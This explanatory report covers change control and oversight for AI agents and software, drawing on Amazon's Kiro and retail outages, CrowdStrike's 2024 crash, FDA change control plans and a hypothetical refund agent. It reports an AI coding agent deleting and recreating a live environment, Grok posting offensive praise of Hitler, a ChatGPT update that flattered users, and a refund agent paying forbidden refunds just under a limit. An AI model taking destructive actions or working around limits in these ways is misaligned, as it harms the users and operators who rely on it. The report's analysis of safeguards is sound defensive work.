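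The monitoring team had the best chance of limiting the harm in July. If it was already working then, it did not get the bot paused until 16 hours after the update went live. The team may have reacted faster than that suggests, because some of those hours were overnight and the worst posts may have started well after the update. But a team that watches for offensive posts also needs the authority to pause the bot at once.

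### Kiro and the interruption of December 2025

The Grok changes altered an AI system, whereas Amazon's trouble came from changes that engineers made to other software, in some cases with the help of agents. Both companies have to decide whether whoever makes a change to a live system, human or agent, can do so without someone else's approval. When a coding agent can work directly on a live system, a single command can be both a run-time action and a change to the system.

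In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described an interruption at AWS involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro, relying on four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, because a role had the wrong access settings. The same could happen with any tool or by hand |
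| Extent | 13 hours, in one system that customers use | One cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, with no inquiries from customers |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Other incidents | Employees described an earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is false |

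The two accounts of the cause are largely compatible. Amazon is right that the faulty role would have let a person delete the environment too. But employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Permissions help determine what an agent can do, so an error in access settings is also an error in the agent's setup. AWS itself tells customers to put changes that give an agent more autonomy in the highest risk tier.

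The accounts don't show whether an engineer with the same access would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data to check this against.

According to the Financial Times, there was no second approver, and having one would probably have helped. A colleague who had to approve the deletion of a live system would at least have asked why it was necessary. Kiro's default request for authorisation is a weaker check, because it goes to the engineer who assigned the task and may already trust the agent's plan.

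Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Approving access doesn't mean reviewing each change made with it. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for a week and Kiro inherits it, Kiro could delete something without anyone but the engineer seeing the command.

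### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV repeats details of two of them from internal documents that Business Insider obtained.

On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, the incident was partly caused by Amazon's AI tool Q and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. An engineering team had released a change without using the formal process for documenting and approving it.

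Amazon disputed the broader claim that AI had caused the outages. It said that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the outage on its own systems, which had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

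An early version of an internal briefing document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing admission.

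The figures for lost orders suggest that AI was not the main problem that week. The 5 March outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the one on 2 March, and the reports attribute it to a skipped approval process. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, traced some failures to a two-person approval rule that was either missing or bypassed. If nobody used the approval process on 5 March, it can't have been the weak point, though it is unknown whether an approver would have spotted the fault.

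A reviewer might not have prevented the wiki incident. A colleague who checked the engineer's plan against the same outdated page would have approved it, though one who knew the system well might have objected. Correcting the page would help every engineer who reads it, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

### The disputed sign-off rule

Amazon disputes the most widely reported remedy. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune that these engineers didn't need this approval, and its public statement called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

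Business Insider described a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems that can directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to record each change in an internal approval tool, use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules, and get two people to review the change. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and said Amazon would also invest in more lasting automated safeguards.

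Amazon's denial could be accurate even if the reset took place, because the reset's rule covers every change to the most important systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. The denial does contradict the report of senior sign-off. Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a practice in only some teams.

The reset is a better design than the reported sign-off rule, which would depend on whether AI had assisted a change. That is hard to define at a company that wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, because almost every change might qualify. An author in a hurry could also not mention the AI's help. According to Amazon, a rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied to any of the March incidents. The reset covered changes to important systems whether a person or AI wrote them. It would also have made senior engineers get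 approval for their own changes.

Neither measure is clearly in force now. If the reset ran for its planned 90 days, it ended in June 2026, and Amazon doesn't appear to have announced what replaced it. Amazon hasn't withdrawn its denial of the senior sign-off rule. AWS introduced its peer review for production access separately and hasn't announced an end to it. In October, Amazon sent engineers a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), urging them to put AI at the centre of their work and describing long-term results as the best way to judge it.

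### What sign-off costs in delay

Amazon has published no figures on how much its extra approvals slowed engineers, but a simple queueing model shows how delay can grow. Suppose a senior engineer needs 15 minutes on average to review a change, changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely. If reviews take up a share *b* of the engineer's available time, a change waits on average 15 × *b* / (1 − *b*) minutes before its review starts. The wait is 15 minutes when *b* is 0.5, 45 minutes when it is 0.75, and 135 minutes when it is 0.9. Going from 0.75 to 0.9 takes only 20% more changes, but it triples the wait.

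Coding agents cause this kind of increase, so a sign-off rule that works well in January can create a long queue by June.

Extra review may cost little compared with an outage. Suppose each of Amazon's 335 systems had ten changes a week and an extra reviewer spent half an hour on each change. Over 13 weeks, that would take about 21,800 hours, or $2.2 million at $100 an hour. Preventing one outage like the one on 5 March would cover this cost if Amazon would have made about 35 cents on each lost order. The figure would be somewhat higher if many of those customers came back later. But the change that caused that outage skipped Amazon's existing approval process, so an extra reviewer would have helped only if engineers could no longer skip that process.

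Delay does the most harm during an outage. At the average rate on 5 March, waiting half an hour for someone to approve a fix would have meant over 500,000 lost orders. A company that requires two approvals should therefore exempt rollbacks to a version it has already approved.

Long queues also tempt engineers to bypass the gate, as AWS warns its customers. Bansal (2026), in the Guardian, quotes an Amazon developer whose managers had made it clear that speed was "the number one priority". One developer's experience may not represent the whole company, but managers who demand both speed and extra approvals give engineers a reason to avoid the approvals. The October memo acknowledges that measures such as the number of code changes can also do harm when managers treat them as targets.

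### Limits on permissions instead of approvals

Some people at Amazon doubt that approvals work well even when nobody skips them. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that having a person in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). People who approve a long series of harmless requests stop paying attention, and they may come to accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) reports that two internal problems led Amazon to prefer automated policies on what an agent may do.

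Brandwine was talking about supervising agents as they work, but the argument also applies to a colleague who approves dozens of changes a day. In the Kiro case, a policy that stopped agents from deleting live systems would have worked however tired the engineer was. Similarly, the refund shop's payment system could reject any refund over $100 that lacks an employee's approval, regardless of the agent's prompt.

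Someone still has to set the permission policy correctly. Amazon blamed the December interruption on a misconfigured role, which is an error in this kind of policy. Relying on permissions therefore makes it more important for a second person to review changes to them. Permission changes are far less frequent than agent actions, so the reviewer is more likely to stay alert.

Permissions also can't control what an agent says with the access it already has. Grok needed no new access to post about South Africa or praise Hitler, because posting replies was its job. In the refund shop, the instruction "look for a way to help" could lead the agent to pay hundreds of forbidden refunds, each below the $100 limit. For changes like these, the shop would need tests of the agent's behaviour, a reviewer who sees the results, or both.

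## CrowdStrike, July 2024: staged rollout and the limits of rollback

Amazon's outage of 5 March followed a change that skipped the approval process. By contrast, the update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024 passed every check the company required and then crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed.

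This case is relevant because of how CrowdStrike released the update, although the update didn't change an AI agent. The company's Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks, receives updates to its code and to content files, which tell the code what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company tested new code automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. Content files needed only to pass an automated validator before they went to customers.

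Companies often treat prompts and settings in the same way, because they look like data and engineers want to change them quickly. AWS's lowest tier and Fetch's lighter checks on settings files are examples.

### A rule for a missing input

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 fields that a detection rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in field 21, because a wildcard accepts anything and the sensor didn't need to look up the missing value.

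On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern for field 21. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a pipe, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read invalid memory past the end. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. The same error in an ordinary application would usually crash only that application.

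| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tool didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| 12 automated test cases | Every rule in them had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value in every field |
| Four earlier rules, released in March and April | They also had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Validator | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

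The validator compared each new rule with the written definition of the feature, but that definition described the sensor incorrectly. A prompt check could fail in the same way. The refund shop's check might confirm that every tool named in a prompt appears in the shop's list of tools. If the list includes a tool that the live agent doesn't have yet, a prompt naming that tool will pass the check, and the agent will fail when it tries to use it.

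A human reviewer would probably have approved the rule, because it used a field that CrowdStrike's definition allowed. The error was in code that had shipped five months earlier. Loading the file on one Windows computer with a current sensor would have been a much better check than human review, but CrowdStrike didn't do this for each new rule.

CrowdStrike had reasons to trust the validator. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) records testimony from Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, that the validator had been in place for over a decade and that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day. At that rate, it would have released roughly 40,000 in ten years, and Meyers knew of no earlier failure of this kind. One failure in 40,000 is a far lower rate than the one in 594 for code changes in Meta's test, although the two companies counted different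 things. The low failure rate didn't protect customers, because CrowdStrike sent each file to all of them at once.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those devices ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. The insurer Parametrix put the losses at $5.4 billion.

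*The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) points out that the 78 minutes measure how long CrowdStrike delivered the file, not how long the outage lasted. The sensor stores content files on disk, and its driver starts early when Windows boots, so a crashed computer could restart, load the same file and crash again before it had time to download the correction.

At first, someone had to restart each computer by hand, delete the file and restart it again. CrowdStrike then produced a USB disk that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a method that worked without anyone at the computer. The trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels reported that automatic recovery worked for some computers stuck in the loop if they had strong network connections. A congressman from Mississippi told Meyers that rural offices could have waited days for a technician. By 29 July, the number of Windows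 sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

### What a canary saves

A staged rollout would have limited the number of computers that needed repair. The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose an agent much busier than the refund shop's handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, and a faulty change harms 2% of the sessions it reaches. The number of harmed sessions is:

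sessions per hour × share on the new version × fault rate × hours until rollback

A million sessions a day is about 41,700 an hour. If the company releases the change to everyone and takes two hours to detect and undo the fault, the fault harms about 1,670 sessions. With a 1% canary, it harms about 17 in the same two hours.

But the canary may take longer than two hours to reveal the fault, because it produces only about eight harmed sessions an hour. If 5% of sessions already go badly on whatever measure the company monitors, about 21 of the canary's 417 sessions an hour would normally go badly, and the fault raises that to 29. The normal count varies by four or five from hour to hour, so a single hour with 29 bad sessions is weak evidence. If the company stops a rollout only when the count is three standard deviations above normal, it needs about 2,900 sessions, or seven hours of canary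 traffic, for a 95% chance of catching this fault.

A full release produces enough sessions to detect the fault in about four minutes. With either a full release or a canary, the fault harms about 58 sessions before it can be detected, because the harmed sessions are the evidence. The canary reduces the harm during delays that more data can't shorten, such as the time an engineer takes to answer an alert or a customer takes to discover a mistake. If those delays add two hours, the full release harms another 1,670 sessions and the canary another 17.

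The same calculation helps set the soak period. Seven hours is the minimum for this fault, and a full day would also cover customers who write at night. Rarer faults take far longer to detect. If the change harmed one session in 1,000, the company would need about a million sessions to detect it, or more than three months with a 1% canary. It would have to widen the rollout before it could expect to see such a fault.

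CrowdStrike's fault was much easier to detect, because affected computers crashed the next time Windows sent a notification about a named pipe. Even a short soak period would probably have exposed it. But a first stage covering 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers would still have crashed 85,000 of them, so the first group should have been CrowdStrike's own machines.

The canary group also has to resemble the users who get the change later. David Weston of Microsoft said that gradual releases guard against "false assumptions" about location and hardware (CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*). For an agent, the canary group should roughly match later users in languages, account types and session lengths. Anthropic's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a canary group of new, short conversations would have missed it.

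### Stopping a release and restoring the old version

The company should write its stop conditions before the release, so that a program can act on them while the engineers are asleep. A single serious event, such as a payment above the agent's limit, can justify stopping at once. Noisier measures, such as complaints, need enough sessions to rule out chance. The program should also compare the canary with other users over the same hours, because a busy Monday could otherwise look like a fault.

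Missing data should count as a warning too. A crashed computer may send no error report, so the first sign of trouble could be a fall in the number of sensors online. An agent that hangs mid-conversation may also fail to record an error, and if the dashboard shows only completed sessions, the faulty version could look better than the old one.

When a rollback condition is met, the quickest response is usually to send new sessions to the old version, as Fetch does when it cuts a component's traffic to zero. A feature flag can do this only if the system can still read it. Similarly, CrowdStrike's correction could reach a crashed computer only if the computer ran long enough to download it. An agent's flag therefore belongs outside the agent, in the software that assigns sessions to versions. The company also has to deal with conversations in progress, because restoring the old prompt doesn't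 remove what the faulty version wrote in them, and the model will read that text again on the next turn.

The company also has to save every part of the old version that the release changed, including the model, tools and format of the agent's memory, because the old prompt may not work with the new parts. It should keep the old version running until the rollout is finished, with enough spare capacity to take back all the traffic. Restoring a model can still be slow. OpenAI's rollback of ChatGPT took about 24 hours.

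After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to add rollback tests. A useful rollback test starts with a system that has already failed. If CrowdStrike had tested on healthy computers the day before the outage, it would have withdrawn a file, seen the computers accept the correction and concluded that rollback worked. In a test environment, an agent's team could deliberately release a version that returns only errors, or one that saves false notes about customers for an hour, and then measure how long a full recovery takes.

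### What a rollback can't undo

An agent can do things during a faulty release that remain done after the old version returns.

| What the faulty version did | What remains after rollback | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money | Customers have the money | Hold payments briefly so that a stop condition can cancel them |
| Sent messages | Customers may have acted on them | Record which version sent each message, so that corrections reach the right people |
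| Deleted records | The records are gone | Hide deleted records for a month before erasing them |
| Saved false notes in memory | The old version reads them | Mark each note with the version that wrote it |
| Replaced a model that the supplier then retired | The old version can't run | Test a fallback model before the retirement date |

When errors continue after a rollback, false notes in the agent's memory can be hard to recognise as the cause. Suppose a faulty prompt leads the refund agent to note on 400 accounts that the customer doesn't need to prove a parcel was late. The shop restores the old prompt, but the agent reads those notes and keeps paying the same customers. Forbidden refunds fall but stay above normal, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the prompt was only part of the problem. If each note has a version number, a program can find all 400 and remove them.

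The shop can go back from a new model to the old one only until the supplier retires the old one. If it switches a week before the retirement date and a fault takes a month to appear, it can't roll back. It should switch early enough to complete the soak period while the old model is still available.

### Why reversibility belongs in the risk tier

The expected loss from a change is roughly *p* × *N* × *u*, where *p* is the chance that the change has a serious fault, *N* is the number of sessions the fault harms before the rollback, and *u* is the average loss per harmed session that remains after the rollback and any clean-up.

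Two changes to the large agent might each have a 1% chance of a fault that would harm 1,670 sessions in a full release. The first rewords the delivery information, and the company can settle each mistake with a $2 credit. The second lets the agent change delivery addresses, and each mistake loses a $300 parcel. The expected loss is about $33 for the first change and $5,000 for the second.

Testing and review can lower *p*. To make the address tool as safe as the new wording by testing alone, the company would have to reduce the chance of a fault from one in 100 to one in 15,000, which is very hard to demonstrate. A canary and a quick rollback lower *N*. A 1% canary would cut the expected loss to about $50 if the company still noticed the fault within two hours. To lower *u*, which none of these measures affects, the company has to change the design before release, for instance by holding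 each new address for a day so that the customer can object.

A tier scheme based only on how likely a fault is and how many people it could reach would put these two changes in the same tier, although one could cost 150 times as much. An irreversible effect should therefore raise a change's tier.

CrowdStrike's outage suggests that a change's risk tier should also depend on whether the system could still accept a rollback if the change failed in the worst way. A content file that a kernel driver loads at startup would have gone into the top tier under this test, whether or not anyone called it code. The Claude Code team applies similar reasoning when it requires a person to approve any edit to its auto-updater. For an agent, the top tier would include changes to the flag system, the release program and the monitoring that triggers a stop.

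### What CrowdStrike changed

In the weeks after the outage, CrowdStrike made or scheduled several repairs:

- The build tool checks that the number of fields matches the number of values.
- The sensor checks that a value exists before reading it, so a similar mismatch shouldn't crash the computer.
- The validator rejects rules that test more fields than the sensor supplies.
- CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release, and tests each field with a specific pattern as well as a wildcard.

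These measures mainly prevent the same fault from recurring. Staged release is the change most likely to limit a different fault. Meyers testified that "we are now treating the content updates as code". Each update goes first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to customers who volunteer as early adopters, and then to general release. CrowdStrike collects data at each stage before widening the release, and rolls the update back if it finds a problem.

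Customers can also delay content or refuse it. The sample settings in CrowdStrike's *Default content update policy* hold back system-critical content for 24 hours. Meyers warned that a customer who waits goes without the newest threat information, and said CrowdStrike can't override that choice. A delay protects a customer only if others install the content first. If nearly everyone chose 24 hours, an unusual fault that didn't appear on CrowdStrike's own computers would reach most customers a day later.

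CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode, which addresses the reason that withdrawing the file failed. Customers can pin their systems to one content version, and the company holds more frequent and demanding recovery exercises. CrowdStrike also promised to appoint a chief resilience officer, and has since appointed Amjad Hussain, a former Amazon Web Services director.

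Most of these ideas were old. In 2007, the security company Symantec also released an update that crashed Windows computers. According to a congressman's statement at the hearing, it then began releasing updates in stages, built an automatic rollback and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike adopted its own versions of staged releases and rollback 17 years later. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires partners in the company's security programme to release updates gradually, monitor them and test their incident response.

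Most of the evidence that CrowdStrike's remedies work comes from CrowdStrike itself. In its 2025 account, the company says that "golden signals" guide each release, but it doesn't name them or report how many faulty files the early stages have stopped or how many computers have recovered by themselves. The most useful figure for customers would be how many computers received each faulty file before CrowdStrike withdrew it.

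## Medical software in the United States: changes approved in advance

AWS and Fetch wrote their own rules for which changes need human review. A company that sells medical software in the United States also has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA reviews most of these products before they go on sale, and normally again before any change that could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with each batch of new data can therefore require repeated submissions.

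In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes to a device and the tests that each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then ship each change without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

### The law and the guidance

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The relevant section of Title 21 of the U.S. Code covers two routes to market. For approval, a maker has to show that a device is safe and effective. For clearance, it has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. On either route, a change that is consistent with the plan needs no new submission.

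The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker changed later under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes whose results the FDA never saw could become the standard for other products.

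FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives advice on writing a plan for a device that uses AI. The current version is the August 2025 reissue. The guidance isn't binding, although the law behind it is. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the reissue has the same central rule as the 2024 text. If the plan lists a change and the maker carries it out exactly as the plan requires, the maker records the change in its own files and ships it.

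### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of the modifications, which lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The description also states how often updates will come, whether software applies them automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to make it more accurate, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers.

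The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people and programs that train the model. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change, and what triggers the work.
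- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are the results a change must achieve before release.
- **Updating:** how the new version reaches users, how they learn what has changed, and how the maker monitors it afterwards. The 2024 text suggests that makers consider whether they need criteria for rolling an update back.

The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. This would catch the slow decline that Fetch's tolerance could allow. If the gate in that example had applied the same tolerance to the original score, it would have blocked the third release instead of the eleventh.

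The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests address those risks, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all the changes. The last two points matter because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined, as OpenAI suspected of its April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### Changes that need a new submission

The FDA's guidance uses invented devices to illustrate which changes a plan would cover.

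| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity still within a set margin of the original | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Analysis of skin lesions for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
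| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Detection of misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

A plan must keep a device within its intended use, which rules out the patient version of the skin software. The plan lists the ventilator change, but that change is ruled out too because the maker couldn't follow the protocol. The reference standard, which is the method for deciding the right answer in each test case, determines what a good score means.

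In the intensive-care example, the maker retrained the model as planned and found that it could also predict instability in advance. The plan contains no test of such predictions, so the maker can't advertise them without a new submission. The refund shop could follow the same principle. If a new version of its agent turned out to be good at spotting fraud, the shop shouldn't let it start refusing refunds on that basis until someone had tested how accurate it was.

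A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The FDA can seek to have the device seized or seek a court order against its maker.

### What happens when a change fails a test

If a change misses its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not shipping the change. Shipping it anyway would require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, which covers the August 2025 version of the guidance.

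The maker may repeat a failed test if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify. The investigation is needed because repeating a test can turn a failure into a pass by luck. If a harmful change has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. A team that reruns a noisy agent evaluation until it passes has the same problem, and usually no rule requires the team to explain the first failure.

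### Fibresolve, a device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change control plan, and its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Some of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA.

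The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If that information is missing, the device uses the first version.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the device identified, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it correctly ruled out.

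| Measure | Acceptance criterion | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | Not worse by 10 points or more | | +3.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | Not worse by 10 points or more | | +1.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

The last two rows show non-inferiority tests. A new version passes only if the data rule out a drop in performance as large as the margin, after allowing for chance. IMVARIA's plan set the margin at 10 points in advance.

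The second version passed, but the plan didn't require it to be better than the first, and the evidence doesn't show that it is. The second version found 37 of the 83 patients and the first found 34, a difference that chance could explain.

Ten percentage points is a generous margin for a device that finds only 41% of cases. With the same statistical uncertainty, a version that found 30 patients would have passed the non-inferiority test. The minimum sensitivity was the stricter requirement, because a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients to show that sensitivity is above 30% at the usual 5% significance level. A team should do this arithmetic before it writes acceptance criteria, because the number of extra failures a percentage allows may not be obvious.

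The test also has some weaknesses:

- Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans, which 137 of the patients had. Specificity among them was 84.5%, but the 95% interval runs from 76.0% to 90.4%, so this group alone doesn't show that it exceeds 80%.
- In patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. The overall figure hides this.
- The records date from 2005 to 2018, and scanners and treatment have changed since.
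- IMVARIA had already used these patients to test the first version. It kept them out of the training data, but a company can gradually fit its product to a test set that it uses repeatedly.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use the plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has identified.

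The public can't always see what a plan allows. The researchers found a list of changes in the public documents for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. These figures don't show how many changes makers have shipped under the plans or whether any of those changes harmed patients, so they can't show whether approval in advance is as safe as a fresh review.

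The approach is nevertheless spreading. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical devices in general among the documents to finalise. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has completed a document on how other countries' agencies could adopt the plans.

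### The people who still approve each change

A plan removes the need for a fresh review by the regulator, but it doesn't by itself remove people from the maker's own process. US rules require makers of finished devices to run a quality system, a documented set of procedures for designing, producing and correcting their products. Makers must review and approve design changes and record the approvals, whether or not a plan covers the change. Since 2 February 2026, the rules have relied mainly on an international standard, ISO 13485.

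The FDA's trust in a plan depends partly on this internal process. If a maker's manufacturing controls break the rules, the FDA must refuse to approve a plan for a device on the approval route, and it may withhold clearance if the failure could seriously endanger health. The plans are therefore weak evidence for shipping agent changes with no reviewer. They show that a regulator will accept tests agreed in advance instead of doing a second review itself, but the maker must still have an approval procedure.

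Some devices update themselves as they learn from new patients. The FDA will consider plans for these automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex. It suggests firm limits on how far the software may alter itself and asks makers to discuss the details with the agency first.

The kind of software in most plans also limits the comparison with agents. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer, which researchers can check against a diagnosis. A refund agent writes free text and takes actions, so it can go wrong in ways that no list of measures covers. The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, it asked for views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

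### The EU rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. The provider of a high-risk AI system must have the system assessed for conformity with the Act before release and again after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act states this exception for systems that continue to learn after release, but its general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

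The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a planned change, so it is unclear whether "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" would be enough. That description would fall well short of the FDA's advice because it includes no test or threshold. The same article calls the FDA's plan the most developed model outside the EU, so European providers may do well to follow it until their own regulators give more detail.

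The FDA reviews every plan for changes itself. Under the AI Act, however, providers of many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, carry out the assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to agree to the planned changes before release.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An agent that only handles shop refunds would probably not count as high-risk under the Act.

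### A change plan for an ordinary agent

The refund shop has no regulator to approve a plan, but its own reviewers could approve one. They would examine the plan once, and the changes it covers could then ship after passing automated checks. A first plan might cover two kinds of edit that the shop makes often.

| Planned change | Bounds | Results required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording replies | The edit leaves the refund rules alone | Correct refund decisions fall by less than 2 points from the original version, after allowing for chance |
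| New limit on reply length | Between 60 and 150 words | The same, and at least 98% of the replies that need a deadline include it |

The 80-word limit would be within bounds and would ship only if the agent still told customers their deadlines. The change "Look for a way to help" would need a reviewer because it edits the refund rules. A program could enforce this boundary if the shop kept those rules in a separate file. Letting the agent change delivery addresses or pay refunds of up to $500 would also need a reviewer, because both are new powers.

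The plan wouldn't cover the new model either. IMVARIA could plan for a new type of model because it designed and trained that model itself. The shop doesn't know what its supplier will release next, so it can't describe the change specifically enough to choose the right tests in advance.

Fixing the thresholds first prevents a team from adjusting them to suit a result it has already seen. If Anthropic had set the largest acceptable loss in a plan before it lowered Claude Code's default effort, staff would have had to justify changing the plan to allow a larger loss. But a fixed threshold helps only if it applies to the right measure. OpenAI could have set strict thresholds for every test it ran in April 2025 and still released a model that flattered users.

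The shop should also copy the non-inferiority test. Suppose the old version of the agent decides 45 of 50 test requests correctly and the new version decides 41 of 50 correctly. Chance could explain the gap, so a gate that blocks only statistically clear drops would let the new version through. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points would block it, because the true drop could be almost 20 points. A team can pass the first kind of gate more easily by testing less, but to pass a non-inferiority test it has to run enough cases to show that the change is safe.

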